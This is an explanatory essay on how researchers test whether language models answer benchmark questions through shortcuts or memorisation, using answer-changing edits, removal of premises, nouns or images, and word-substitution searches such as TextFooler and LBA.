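Edits that change the correct answer take a lot of work because somebody has to figure out each new answer. For logic problems, a program can do this. *Beyond Surface Forms* (Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi, 2026) takes this approach to editing questions from three benchmarks, including FOLIO, in which a model decides whether a conclusion is true, false or uncertain given some premises, and Logical Deduction, in which it determines the order of a set of objects.

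They began with each problem written as logical formulas. A program then changed one logical operator at a time. In FOLIO, it could turn "or" into "and", exchange "or" with "either but not both", or delete a "not". In Logical Deduction, it could exchange "less than" with "greater than", or "equal" with "not equal". After each change, a solver recomputed the answer, so the researchers knew whether the edit had changed the correct answer and, if so, what the new one was. Finally, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash revised the original English sentence to match the new formula. For example, it changed "right" to "left" in "The blue book is to the right of the yellow book". Three annotators checked 90 of these sentences, and the majority accepted 89.

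Thatikonda and colleagues ran the edited questions on seven open models with between 1 billion and 27 billion parameters, all far weaker than the leading models of 2026. Answer-preserving edits made little difference on average. A single such edit changed accuracy on FOLIO by between −5.6 and +5.9 points, although many individual answers switched between right and wrong. The averages also barely changed when the researchers applied several such edits in a row. This second result is weaker evidence than it appears, because only 26 of the 117 FOLIO questions allowed a second edit, and when a question allowed no further edit, the researchers counted the model's answer to the unedited version.

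Edits that changed the answer lowered accuracy much more. Six of the seven models lost between 16 and 29 points on FOLIO, while Phi-4-mini lost about 5. Qwen3-4B, the best of them, fell from 94.0% to 71.3%. Losses on Logical Deduction were smaller, at most 13 points, and the smallest model gained 3.

The contrast on FOLIO fits the idea that models reproduce familiar answers, but the questions whose answers changed may also be harder. As Thatikonda and colleagues acknowledge, an edit that changes the answer often requires substantially different reasoning. The two kinds of edit also came from overlapping but different groups of questions, 68 for edits that keep the answer and 50 for edits that change it. A tester could check for difficulty by measuring how well the same models do on unedited questions with the same correct answer as the edited ones. A model that is generally bad at recognising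 "uncertain" conclusions will do badly on every edit that makes a conclusion uncertain.

### How often would a model give the old answer by accident?

Thatikonda and colleagues looked for more direct evidence of memory by counting how often a model gave the original answer after the edit had made it wrong. On FOLIO, the models did this on 16% to 42% of the 69 edited items. The researchers tested whether each rate was above 10% and concluded that every model except Qwen retained some old answers.

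Ten per cent is too low a bar. FOLIO has three possible answers, so after an answer-changing edit there are two ways to be wrong, and one of them is the old answer. A model that chose between them at random would give the old answer in half of its errors. If its accuracy on the edited items is *a*, the retention to expect by accident is

$$\frac{1-a}{2}$$

This is more than 10% for any model with an accuracy below 80%, and none of the seven scored above 71.3%. A fairer measure is how far each model's retention exceeds its own accidental rate.

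| Model | Accuracy after the edit | Old answer expected by accident | Old answer observed | Excess, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-1B | 26.7% | 36.7% | 36.2% | 0 |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.7% | 28.7% | 30.4% | 2 |
| Gemma3-12B | 58.0% | 21.0% | 29.0% | 8 |
| Gemma3-27B | 56.7% | 21.7% | 27.5% | 6 |
| Llama3-8B | 32.7% | 33.7% | 42.0% | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 71.3% | 14.3% | 15.9% | 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | 53.3% | 23.3% | 23.2% | 0 |

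Chance accounts for most of the retention. (The figures are approximate because Thatikonda and colleagues averaged accuracy by question and retention by edited item.) Llama3-8B has the largest excess over chance. It made about 46 errors, and 29 of them were the old answer. If each error had a 50% chance of being the old answer, we would expect 23, give or take three or four. This excess and the similar one for Gemma3-12B are suggestive, but with seven models and only 69 items, the evidence is weak.

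Logical Deduction may offer better evidence, even though its retention rates look lower, at 3% to 24%. Many of its questions have more than three options, so a model choosing wrong answers at random would pick the old answer in fewer than half of its errors. Gemma3-12B picked the old answer in about 62% of its errors, and Gemma3-27B in about 51%. The share was much smaller for the weakest models, which suggests that they were often guessing.

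Even a clear excess of original answers wouldn't prove that a model had memorised the benchmark. A model that overlooks one changed word will work through the original problem and give the original answer. To distinguish memorisation from misreading, a tester could write new logic problems that have never been online, make the same kind of edit, and present only the edited versions. A model can still misread the changed sentence, but it has no old answer to remember.

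### Changing the length of the options

In multiple-choice questions, a tester can edit the options instead of the question. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (*Stress Testing Generalization*, 2025) suspected that models prefer longer options. They had GPT-4o pad the options in MMLU, a benchmark of about 14,000 questions on 57 subjects, with material that should not help anyone find the answer. In their example, a question about the capital of France, the option "Paris" is followed by a remark about the city's art, fashion and cuisine.

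In their best-known result, Qwen2.5 1.5B, a small model, scored 60% on the original questions, 89% after an edit that lengthened only the right option, and 36% after a separate edit that lengthened only one wrong option. A model following the rule would score the same after either edit, so the rise is as much evidence of a shortcut as the fall, though a tester looking only for drops would have recorded it as a success.

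| Model | Original options | Right option longer | One wrong option longer | All wrong options longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.3% | 89.0% | 36.3% | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.5% | 85.6% | 53.6% | 64.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 78.8% | 93.6% | 70.6% | 82.4% |
| GPT-4o | 85.2% | 89.7% | 83.3% | 85.6% |

The last column shows why the cue must be described precisely. If models favoured long options, lengthening all three wrong ones should have lowered their scores sharply. Instead, Llama 3.1 8B's score barely changed and the other two models improved. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the right option now stood out as the only one that hadn't been lengthened. The cue may therefore be closer to "the option that differs from the rest" than to "the longest option", and the two predict opposite results for this edit.

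Lengthening an option also adds words that may carry information. GPT-4o had access to the right answer when it wrote the padding. Zhao and colleagues found no problem in 99 of the 100 rewrites they checked by hand, but a faint hint is easy to miss. In a separate run with Llama 3.1 8B, they controlled the length of the padded options. The score rose with the length of the right option, from 70.0% with the shortest versions to 84.0% with the longest. Lengthening a wrong option lowered the score by 1 to 5 points, with no steady trend. If the effect were purely a preference for length, the score should also have fallen steadily as the wrong option got longer.

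Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas (2026), in *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, used better controls. They gave models a photograph (of a bird, for example) and four descriptions to choose from. They made the right description longer or shorter than the others, and also ran versions in which all four were long or all four were short. When every description was short and left out the species name, GPT-4o scored 62.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 54.5%. Lengthening the three wrong descriptions lowered GPT-4o's score to 45.2% but left Claude's at 54.5%.

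Claude scored 11 points lower when the right description was short and the wrong ones were long than when all four were long (65.3%). It did no better when all four were short, so the whole loss can be explained by a short description giving the model fewer details to match against the picture. Without the all-short version, the loss would have looked like length bias. Claude's score rose to 80.0% when the right description was long and the wrong ones were short, but the long description also listed more of the bird's features, so this condition can't show whether Claude favored length or used the extra evidence.

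Options can also carry an answer-changing edit. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, asked ten models to rewrite multiple-choice questions so that "none of the above" became correct, and then to answer their own rewritten questions. If a model chose the intended answer at a rate *C*, and guessing would produce it at a rate *p*, its corrected score was

$$\frac{C-p}{1-p}$$

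which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. GPT-5.2 scored 0.13 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.31, with standard errors of 0.16 and 0.21, so neither was clearly better than guessing. A model that habitually picks one of the concrete options would get such a score. So would a model that botched the rewriting and left the right option in place, and in that case choosing the option would be correct. The test can't tell these apart, because the model under test wrote the edits and nobody else worked out the new key.

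## Removing the information a correct answer needs

In a removal test, the tester deletes the information needed to answer each question, keeps the original answer key and runs the model again. Unlike an edit that changes the correct answer, this doesn't require the tester to work out a new one, because nobody should be able to answer the question afterwards. A model that relied on the deleted information should now do no better than guessing. If it still gets many answers right, it may be using a cue or something the tester forgot to delete, or it may have memorized the item. It may also have learned enough about the subject to answer without the missing information.

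### Hypotheses without premises

Most natural language inference benchmarks use three labels for how a hypothesis relates to a premise. The hypothesis is an entailment if it must be true given the premise, a contradiction if it must be false, and neutral if it could be either. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta et al., 2018) gives an example from SNLI, a benchmark of about 570,000 sentence pairs. In the premise, a woman selling bamboo sticks talks to two men on a loading dock. The entailed hypothesis is that at least three people are on the dock, and the neutral one is that she sells the sticks to help provide for her family. The contradiction is that she "is not taking money for any of her sticks".

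Without the premise, there should be no way to tell which label is right. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, using only single words and pairs of neighbouring words. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test items correctly, while always giving the most common label would have scored 34.3%. On MNLI, a later benchmark with more varied premises, it scored 53.9% and 52.3% on the two test sets, compared with about 35% for always giving the most common label.

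The cues came from the habits of the crowdworkers who wrote the items. Each worker received a premise and had to write one hypothesis for each label. For a contradiction, they often added a negation or wrote that somebody was sleeping. For a neutral hypothesis, they added a purpose or a cause, and for an entailment, they replaced a specific word such as "dog" with a general one such as "animal". The word "cat" was also a cue for contradiction, probably because many of the photographs that SNLI's premises described showed dogs.

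Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten benchmarks. Their hypothesis-only model beat the most-common-label baseline on six of them. On one, it scored 86.6%, while the best published result for a model given both sentences was 80.6%. They also noted that a model might label a hypothesis correctly because it has learned facts about the world, such as that humans typically have 23 pairs of chromosomes. They thought this might count as a form of understanding, unlike learning crowdworkers' habits.

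### What a model could do and what it does

Gururangan and colleagues also tested three leading models of the time on complete items. The best scored 93.4% on the SNLI items that the hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly and 72.7% on the rest. They concluded that the models relied heavily on the same cues. The gap fits that conclusion, but items with an obvious cue may also be easier for a model that reads both sentences. The 72.7% score is also far above chance.

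Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether models ignore the premise when they are given it. They trained one copy of RoBERTa on hypotheses alone, which scored 70% on SNLI, and another on complete items, which scored 91%. They then picked items that the hypothesis-only copy or a simple word-counting model had labelled correctly, and rewrote the premises so that a different label became right. In one item, the hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original premise puts the girl in a lush green field, which contradicts the hypothesis. The new premise puts her on an ox in the Sahara, which entails it.

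A model that ignored the premise would mostly keep the old label. The copy trained on complete items gave the new label 76% to 90% of the time for five of the six possible label changes, but only 42% when a neutral item had become an entailment. It had learned to use the premise even though it could have done well on SNLI without it. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covers more tasks and datasets and reports more mixed results, with some models relying on part of the input, depending on the task and the data. A removal test can therefore show that a benchmark allows a shortcut, but finding out whether a model uses it requires an edit that changes the correct answer.

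A low score doesn't show that a benchmark is free of shortcuts either. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) describes items with one code word planted in the premise and another in the hypothesis, chosen so that only the combination reveals the label. A model given both sentences can score 100% without any inference, but a classifier given only one can do no better than chance. A hypothesis-only classifier would also miss some natural shortcuts, such as answering "yes" whenever the hypothesis appears word for word in the premise.

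### Deleting the nouns

In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, from November 2026, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested whether large language models that do well on damaged items are using cues or remembering the benchmark. They damaged items in 19 ways, such as deleting every noun, keeping only the nouns and verbs, shuffling the words, or removing the premise. Without its nouns, the contradiction about the bamboo seller would read "A is not taking for any of her". Nobody could tell whether that contradicts anything, but a model could still use the "not" as a cue.

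They tested four open models, including two sizes of OLMo 3, whose training data are public, and four models that they could reach only through a provider's service. For comparison, they also trained smaller models such as RoBERTa on the task itself. To compare models that started from different scores, they calculated the share of above-chance performance that each one kept:

$$R=100\cdot\frac{s_{\text{pert}}-c}{s_{\text{clean}}-c}$$

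Here *s*<sub>clean</sub> is the score on intact items, *s*<sub>pert</sub> is the score on damaged ones, and *c* is the score expected from guessing, which is 33.3% with three labels. An *R* of 100 means that the damage did not lower the score, and an *R* of 0 means that the model did no better than guessing on the damaged items. On MNLI, OLMo 3 32B scored 89.3% on intact items and 69.8% without nouns, so it kept (69.8 − 33.3) / (89.3 − 33.3), or 65%, of its above-chance performance. Dividing 69.8 by 89.3 would give 78%, but by that measure the model would keep 37% of its performance if it only guessed on the damaged items.

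Accuracy can also fall for a reason unrelated to missing information. Faced with damaged text, many models drift towards one favourite answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave its most frequent answer to 52% of intact MNLI items and to 87% of items without nouns. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for this with centred accuracy. For each kind of damage, they took the score that the model gave each label, subtracted that label's average score over all the items, and counted the label with the highest remaining score as the model's answer:

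$$\hat{y}_i=\arg\max_a\Big(s_i(a)-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}s_j(a)\Big)$$

Suppose a model gives "neutral" an average score of 5 and "contradiction" an average of 2. On one item it scores them 5 and 4, so its raw answer is "neutral". Subtracting the averages leaves 0 for "neutral" and 2 for "contradiction", so the centred answer is "contradiction". The correction uses no answer keys. It suits benchmarks such as MNLI, where the labels are about equally common. On a benchmark where some labels are much more common than others, it would also remove a justified preference for the common labels.

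Correcting for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's bias towards one answer raises *R* from 22% to 49%, so the bias accounted for about a third of the apparent loss. OLMo 3 32B had a weaker bias, and the correction raises its *R* only from 65% to 70%, based on centred scores of 90.8% and 73.3%.

The table gives the share of its above-chance performance that each model kept when nouns were removed. Annotators for the ANLI benchmark wrote hypotheses to fool strong models, which left fewer cues.

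| Model | MNLI | ANLI | Scored by |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained on the task | 72% | 24% | Raw accuracy |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70% | 19% | Centred accuracy |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68% | 14% | Centred accuracy |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63% | 29% | Centred accuracy |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 26% | Centred accuracy |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% | 25% | Centred accuracy |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47% | 25% | Centred accuracy |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36% | 23% | Raw accuracy |
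| Grok 4.7, with reasoning | 43% | 38% | Raw accuracy |

The models that answered directly kept 36% to 72% on MNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. Mistral Large 3's 36% is probably too low, because the model returned no label scores to centre. Size made little difference. The two OLMo models kept almost the same share on MNLI, although the larger one scored 10 points higher on intact ANLI items.

Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, kept nearly as much accuracy on ANLI as on MNLI. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis advise caution about this exception, which is based on raw accuracy on the first 400 items of each task.

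### Memory or cues?

MNLI is old and widely copied, so models might have kept their scores because they had memorized it. To check for this, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis asked Qwen3.8-27B to fill in a missing word in each item, measured the probability two models assigned to the rarest words, and searched an earlier OLMo training collection for exact 13-word matches.

The word-guessing test can mislead because a model can copy the missing word from the other sentence. At first, Qwen recovered the exact word in 43% to 70% of the sentence pairs, mostly by copying. When the missing word appeared nowhere else in the item, the rate fell to between 23% and 35%, and was about as high for ANLI as for MNLI.

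The search of the training text gave evidence against the memory explanation. It found the premises of 72% of the items in ANLI's first round but only 21% of those in MNLI, so the models had probably seen more of the source text for the benchmark on which they did worse. Items whose premises were in the training text also held up no better than the others. Seven of 80 comparisons showed a clear difference, some in each direction, and about four would be expected to by chance.

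Next, they trained a hypothesis-only classifier, which labelled 54.3% of MNLI items correctly, and compared these guessable items with the rest. OLMo 3 32B lost 7.5 points less on the guessable items when the nouns were removed, 10.2 points less when the words were in random order, and 18.1 points less when the premise was missing. But when only nouns and verbs remained, the two OLMo models and Qwen lost 2.3 to 4.4 points more on the guessable items than on the rest.

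The reversal helps to identify the cue. If guessable items were simply easier, or if the models remembered them better, accuracy on them should have held up better under every kind of damage. A cue in function words such as "not", "no" and "never" should help only while those words remain. With only nouns and verbs left, the bamboo contradiction becomes "woman is taking money sticks", which no longer hints at a contradiction.

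Another comparison in the paper supports the same conclusion. "Not" and "never" normally count as adverbs. Keeping adverbs along with the nouns and verbs raised OLMo 3 32B's retention from 38% to 59% on MNLI, but only from 8% to 9% on ANLI. Keeping adjectives instead raised it to 55% on MNLI and 18% on ANLI.

The evidence is weaker for models accessed through a provider's service. On MNLI, GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on the guessable items when the nouns were missing, the opposite of what we would expect if it relied on the shortcut. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did better on the guessable items only when the premise was missing, and Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7 showed no reliable difference. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis acknowledge that these models may have memorised MNLI, or may use cues that the study's simple classifier missed.

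### Items that no model had seen

To rule out memorization, the researchers built 368 new items with premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. For most items, two language models that were not part of the test wrote the hypotheses, either following MNLI's instructions and examples or avoiding the best-known cues. Fourteen volunteers labelled the items without seeing the intended answers, and the researchers kept only those on which the labels agreed. This left 168 items in MNLI's style, 148 written to avoid cues, and 52 pairs of sentences from different versions of Wikipedia articles.

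With the nouns removed, all eight language models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style items than on the others. Qwen3.8-27B had the widest gap, at 72% against 47%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the narrowest, at 53% against 49%. With only nouns and verbs left, all seven models tested kept more of their performance on the items without cues, 62% to 74% compared with 42% to 59%. Memory of these items can't explain either result. Grok 4.7 also showed the first pattern, so reasoning had not stopped the cues from affecting it.

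The two sets differ in other ways, however. The hypotheses written to avoid cues are longer, and most items had a label from only one volunteer. The instructions also did not remove every cue, since the hypothesis-only classifier still correctly labelled 41.9% of the items written to avoid cues, compared with 65.5% of the MNLI-style items. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypotheses written by language models often contain cues to their labels, and that different models seem to leave similar cues.

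All eight models also scored at least 93% on the intact items without cues, so they could do the task when no obvious cue was available. They still used cues when the damaged items contained little else to go on. A model's answers to damaged items are therefore poor evidence of how it answers intact ones.

### When knowledge fills the gap

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also tested six models on BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark in which each yes-or-no question comes with passages of evidence. They removed or damaged the evidence and left the questions intact. Models tended to say "yes" when the evidence was poor, so the researchers measured how often a model gave a higher "yes" score to a question whose answer was yes than to one whose answer was no. Guessing would give 50%.

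Without any evidence, five of the models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance on BioASQ, compared with 26% to 51% on MNLI when they saw only the hypothesis. Further tests found no sign that cues in the BioASQ questions explained the higher figures. A classifier trained on the questions alone scored 64.5% on recent test sets, slightly below the 64.9% from always giving the more common answer. Reducing the evidence to nouns and verbs also did little harm to performance, so there was no sign of a cue in the function words. The researchers also found no signs of memorisation.

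The most likely explanation is that the models already knew the biology. That would be a serious problem if the benchmark is meant to test whether a model bases its answers on the evidence supplied, but not if it is meant to test biomedical knowledge.

### Answering without the question

In a multiple-choice test, the tester can delete the question and show only the options. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, did this with four open models on three benchmarks, and the models beat the score from always picking the most common answer in 11 of the 12 combinations. LLaMA-2 70B had the highest score, 58.5% on HellaSwag, where the model picks the best of four endings to a passage. People wrote HellaSwag's right endings and a program wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style may have given the answers away.

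Another removal test checked whether models had memorized which letter was correct. It kept the question but replaced all four options with the right answer, so only a model that remembered the letter could beat chance. The models did barely better than the baseline on this test and two similar ones. This is evidence that they had not memorized the letters, but they could still have remembered the wording of the right answers.

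A model that answers correctly without seeing the question may have worked out what the question was instead of using a shortcut. Suppose the options are styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. Picking the can because it is the only drink would be a shortcut. But a model could also infer that the question is about recycling and answer it on that basis, which takes some of the knowledge the question is meant to test.

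Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, examined the written reasoning of newer models that were given only the answer options. GPT-5 scored 55.7% this way on ARC, a set of school science questions. The researchers read 180 reasoning samples from three other models. When a model guessed at the missing question, its guess matched the real one 83% of the time if it chose the right option and 9% of the time if it chose a wrong one. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer, and the researchers treat it only as soft evidence.

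*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) turned this idea into a tool for checking benchmarks. Three models answer from the options alone and then guess the question. The tool reports a shortcut only if they choose the right option but the guessed question doesn't match the real one. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the models chose the right option without seeing the question on 83% of items, but the tool reported shortcuts on only 6%.

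The true figure could be higher. The same study found 47% of TruthfulQA's items online, and a model that had memorised an item might "infer" its question perfectly. The models also guess the question after answering, so a correct guess doesn't prove that they used it to choose. The language model that compares the questions also makes mistakes. It agreed with human annotators on 82% of a sample, while labelling every item as sound would have scored 64%. The tool can also overestimate the figure, since a model that picks the only true statement among falsehoods may not need the question.

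### Medical questions without the picture

Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, removed the images from questions from two medical journals and left the text unchanged. Each question pairs a short account of a patient with one or more images. Without the images, GPT-5's score fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on questions from NEJM and from 86.6% to 82.9% on questions from JAMA. A correct answer without the image doesn't by itself show that the model used a shortcut, because the account of the patient may be enough for a diagnosis. Clinicians who reviewed the benchmarks judged that most of the JAMA questions could be answered from the text.

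Gu and colleagues therefore selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed required the image. The questions have five options, so guessing would score 20%. The values in the last column come from applying Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's formula to the results.

| Model | With image | Without image | Above-chance performance kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.3% | 37.7% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.4% | 37.1% | 36% |
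| o3 | 61.7% | 37.7% | 42% |
| o4-mini | 58.9% | 33.7% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 46.3% | 3.4% | −63% |

GPT-4o's figure is negative because it often refused to choose an option when the image was missing. Refusing was sensible, but refusals count as wrong answers when accuracy is calculated. Testers should report refusals separately, because otherwise a cautious model may look incompetent and one that guesses may look good.

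The other four models were getting information from somewhere. When Gu and colleagues replaced all four wrong options with options from unrelated questions, GPT-5's score without images fell to 20.0%, which is exactly chance. Its score with images rose to 90.9%, because the wrong options were now easier to rule out. The original set of options must therefore have helped the model guess. The model may have used a cue in how the options fit together, or it may have remembered the whole set, which is possible because many of the questions are online.

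Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, removed the images or videos from six benchmarks, three of them medical, and tested four models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy. That figure includes the correct answers expected from guessing, so it makes the problem look larger than it is. On one medical benchmark with five options per question, GPT-5.1 scored 65.5% with images and about 44% without. It kept 67% of its accuracy but only 52% of its above-chance accuracy, which is still a lot for a test of visual understanding.

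The prompt's wording also affected the result. Asadi and colleagues normally asked the question as if the image were there, and the models often described details of a picture that didn't exist. When they instead told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for a best guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. Testers who only use prompts that disclose the missing image may therefore underestimate how much a model can do without it.

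To show that cues alone could be enough, Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on the questions and answers from a chest X-ray benchmark. On test questions held back from the public, it beat the leading image-reading models and scored over 10% higher than radiologists on average. The base model was released a year before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have memorised the test. Like the results from the hypothesis-only classifiers, this shows a weakness in the benchmark but does not show that other models exploit it.

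Deleting every question that a model can answer without the image leaves a set that can't give a fair estimate of how well a model interprets images. Asadi and colleagues removed any question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without its image, which left about a quarter of each benchmark. On the remaining microscopy questions, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with the images, below the 20% expected from guessing. The filter had removed questions that the models answered by lucky guesses, along with those that contained real cues, and kept the ones on which the models guessed wrong.

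Images also contribute much more in some subjects than in others. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that the image raises accuracy by between 1 and 77 percentage points across ten domains. *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that when a model has the image, its answer alone can't show whether it used it.

Changing the image can show whether a model uses it. In 40 NEJM questions, Gu and colleagues swapped the image for one that made a wrong option right. GPT-5 scored 83.3% on the originals and 51.7% on the new versions. They interpret this drop as brittle reliance on learned links between images and answers. But a model that ignored the images would give the same answer to both versions of a question and could be right on only one, so its two scores could not add up to more than 100%. GPT-5's scores add up to 135%, so the image must have affected its answers on at least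 35% of the questions. GPT-4o scored 36.7% and 41.7%, which add up to 78%, so its scores don't show whether it used the images.

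## What the tester must be able to see, and how to search for edits

Most edits so far have come from people who suspected a particular cue and wrote edits to target it. A tester who doesn't suspect a particular cue, or who wants the edits that most hurt one model's performance, has to search for them by trying an edit, looking at what the model returns, and using the result to choose the next edit. How well this works depends on how much the model returns and how often the tester can query it.

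### Levels of access

Among Jia and Liang's adversaries, AddOneSent prepares its sentences without querying the model, AddSent needs the model's final answers, and AddAny needs its probabilities. Many newer models also write out their reasoning, which a search for edits can use too.

A tester who can't send any queries can still write edits aimed at a suspected cue and run them later. Outside evaluators sometimes can't query a model before its release. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that if evaluators have to wait for the commercial version, its safety measures may hide what the model can do, and rate limits may leave them with too few answers for a statistically sound result.

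A tester needs only the model's final answers to score any prepared set of edits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that most outside evaluators currently have black-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argues that auditors should always get at least black-box access. The evidence from such access is unambiguously about the system itself, and the same test still works when developers change how they train the system.

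Probabilities show whether an edit has brought the model closer to a mistake, even if its answer stays the same. Charnock and colleagues note that a tester could also use them to work out details such as the model's size, which gives companies a reason to withhold them. Without probabilities, a tester can ask the model to state its confidence, though the stated figure may not match the model's behaviour. The tester can also repeat the question and count the answers. If a model answers correctly 90% of the time, estimating that rate with a standard error of five percentage points takes 36 queries per edit instead of one.

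Visible reasoning can show which details a model mentioned before it answered. It can also help a tester tell a refusal from a failure to solve the problem.

Each level of access requires different assumptions about the model and the service that runs it:

| The search uses | Model version | Repeatable outputs | Queries | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the model | The same for original and edited items | Random errors partly average out over many items | One per original item and one per edited item | The tester reports them separately |
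| Final answers | Fixed throughout the search | A random error looks like a successful edit, so the tester has to repeat the query | Often hundreds per item | The tester decides in advance whether a refusal ends the search |
| Probabilities or stated confidence | Fixed throughout the search | Differences between edits must exceed the variation between runs | Several per word in a word-by-word search | A refusal may come without usable figures |
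| Visible reasoning | Fixed, with no change in how much reasoning the provider shows | The same question can produce different reasoning each time | Few, but with long responses | The reasoning may show what caused the refusal |

If a provider updates a model during a search, an answer may change because of the update rather than the edit. Charnock and colleagues also stress that evaluators need access to a version even after its successor comes out, so that others can repeat the work. Evaluators can also have little time. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

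The tester needs to decide how to score refusals before the search starts. If refusals count as wrong answers, the search will tend to select wording that triggers safety filters, which reveals little about shortcuts. If the tester discards them, a model that refuses the hardest items will get an inflated score.

### Searching word by word

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, a program that tries to change a model's answer by replacing words with near-synonyms. TextFooler needs the model's answers and confidence scores, and it works in four steps.

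1. Rank the words. TextFooler deletes each word in turn and measures how much the score for the right answer falls.
2. Propose substitutes. Starting with the highest-ranked word, it collects up to 50 words with similar meanings.
3. Filter them. It discards substitutes that are a different part of speech, and those that change the meaning of the text too much according to a separate program.
4. Query the model. If any remaining substitute changes the answer, TextFooler picks the one that keeps the text closest to the original and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the substitute that most reduces the score for the right answer and moves on to the next word.

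Write *F*<sub>Y</sub>(*X*) for the model's score for the right answer *Y* on text *X*, and *X*<sub>∖w</sub> for the text without the word *w*. The importance of *w* is

$$I_w=F_Y(X)-F_Y(X_{\setminus w})$$

If deleting the word changes the model's answer, TextFooler also adds the rise in the score for the new answer.

One film review complained of "contrived situations" and characters "totally" estranged from reality. TextFooler replaced the quoted words with "engineered circumstances" and "fully", which changed an older neural network's classification of the review as positive or negative.

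BERT's accuracy fell from 86.0% to 11.5% on short film reviews and from 89.4% to 4.0% on SNLI. The search took an average of 166 queries per review, with reviews about 20 words long, and 60 per SNLI item. Longer texts took more queries, with an average of 4,403 for news articles of about 885 words.

Most of TextFooler's effect came from the ranking. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words but chose them at random, BERT's accuracy was still 68.3% on the reviews and 59.2% on SNLI. A tester who can't see the model's scores can't rank words this way.

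These low scores don't identify a shortcut. TextFooler ranks words by their influence on the answer, but some words should influence it, such as "contrived" in a negative review. TextFooler also skips function words such as "the", "when" and "none" to protect the grammar, so it can't test the kind of cue that the removal tests found in MNLI. A tester would have to look for a pattern in the failures, then write a new edit for the suspected cue and a control edit.

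### When the model returns only an answer

Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.95. One substitute lowers this to 0.60 and another lowers it to 0.94. The model is still right after both edits, so a tester needs to see the probabilities, not just the answers, to know that the first edit is the one to build on.

An early way around this was to search gradually farther from the original sentence. In *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017) represented each sentence as a point in space, sampled 100 points near it, turned them back into sentences and ran the model on those. If no answer changed, they sampled from a slightly larger area. In one item, the premise was that a man was grilling. A simple classifier changed its answer from contradiction to entailment when the hypothesis "The man is walking his dog" became "The man is walking by the dog".

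Later methods work in the opposite direction. They replace words at random until the answer changes, then restore as many of the original words as they can while the answer stays wrong. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) improved on this by counting how often a change at each position coincided with a wrong answer. It combines these counts with measures of similarity and fluency to choose which edits to test with a query.

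Guo and colleagues gave each method a fixed number of queries per text and counted how often it made BERT answer wrongly. The table compares TextFooler, which had access to BERT's scores, with LBA, which had access only to BERT's answers.

| Texts | Queries allowed | TextFooler succeeded | LBA succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 50 | 13.7% | 90.7% |
| Short film reviews | 100 | 51.9% | 93.6% |
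| Short film reviews | 150 | 73.2% | 94.6% |
| Long film reviews | 400 | 40.3% | 87.3% |
| Long film reviews | 700 | 66.0% | 88.8% |
| Long film reviews | 1,000 | 75.0% | 93.3% |

LBA succeeded more often than TextFooler, even though it had less information. TextFooler uses its first queries to rank words and then changes one word at a time. LBA starts by changing words at random until the answer is wrong, which often takes few queries but can leave little of the original text. It then uses its remaining queries to make the edit smaller. The other answer-only methods in the study start the same way and had the same success rates, but with 50 queries the best of them changed 21.6% of the words in a short review, compared with 14.0% for LBA.

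The lack of guidance therefore affects the size of the edits more than the success rate. Large edits can also change the right answer. When ten volunteers labelled a sample of LBA's edited short reviews, they agreed with the original label only 70.4% of the time. A tester who reported only the success rate would count many reviews whose right answer had changed as failures by the model.

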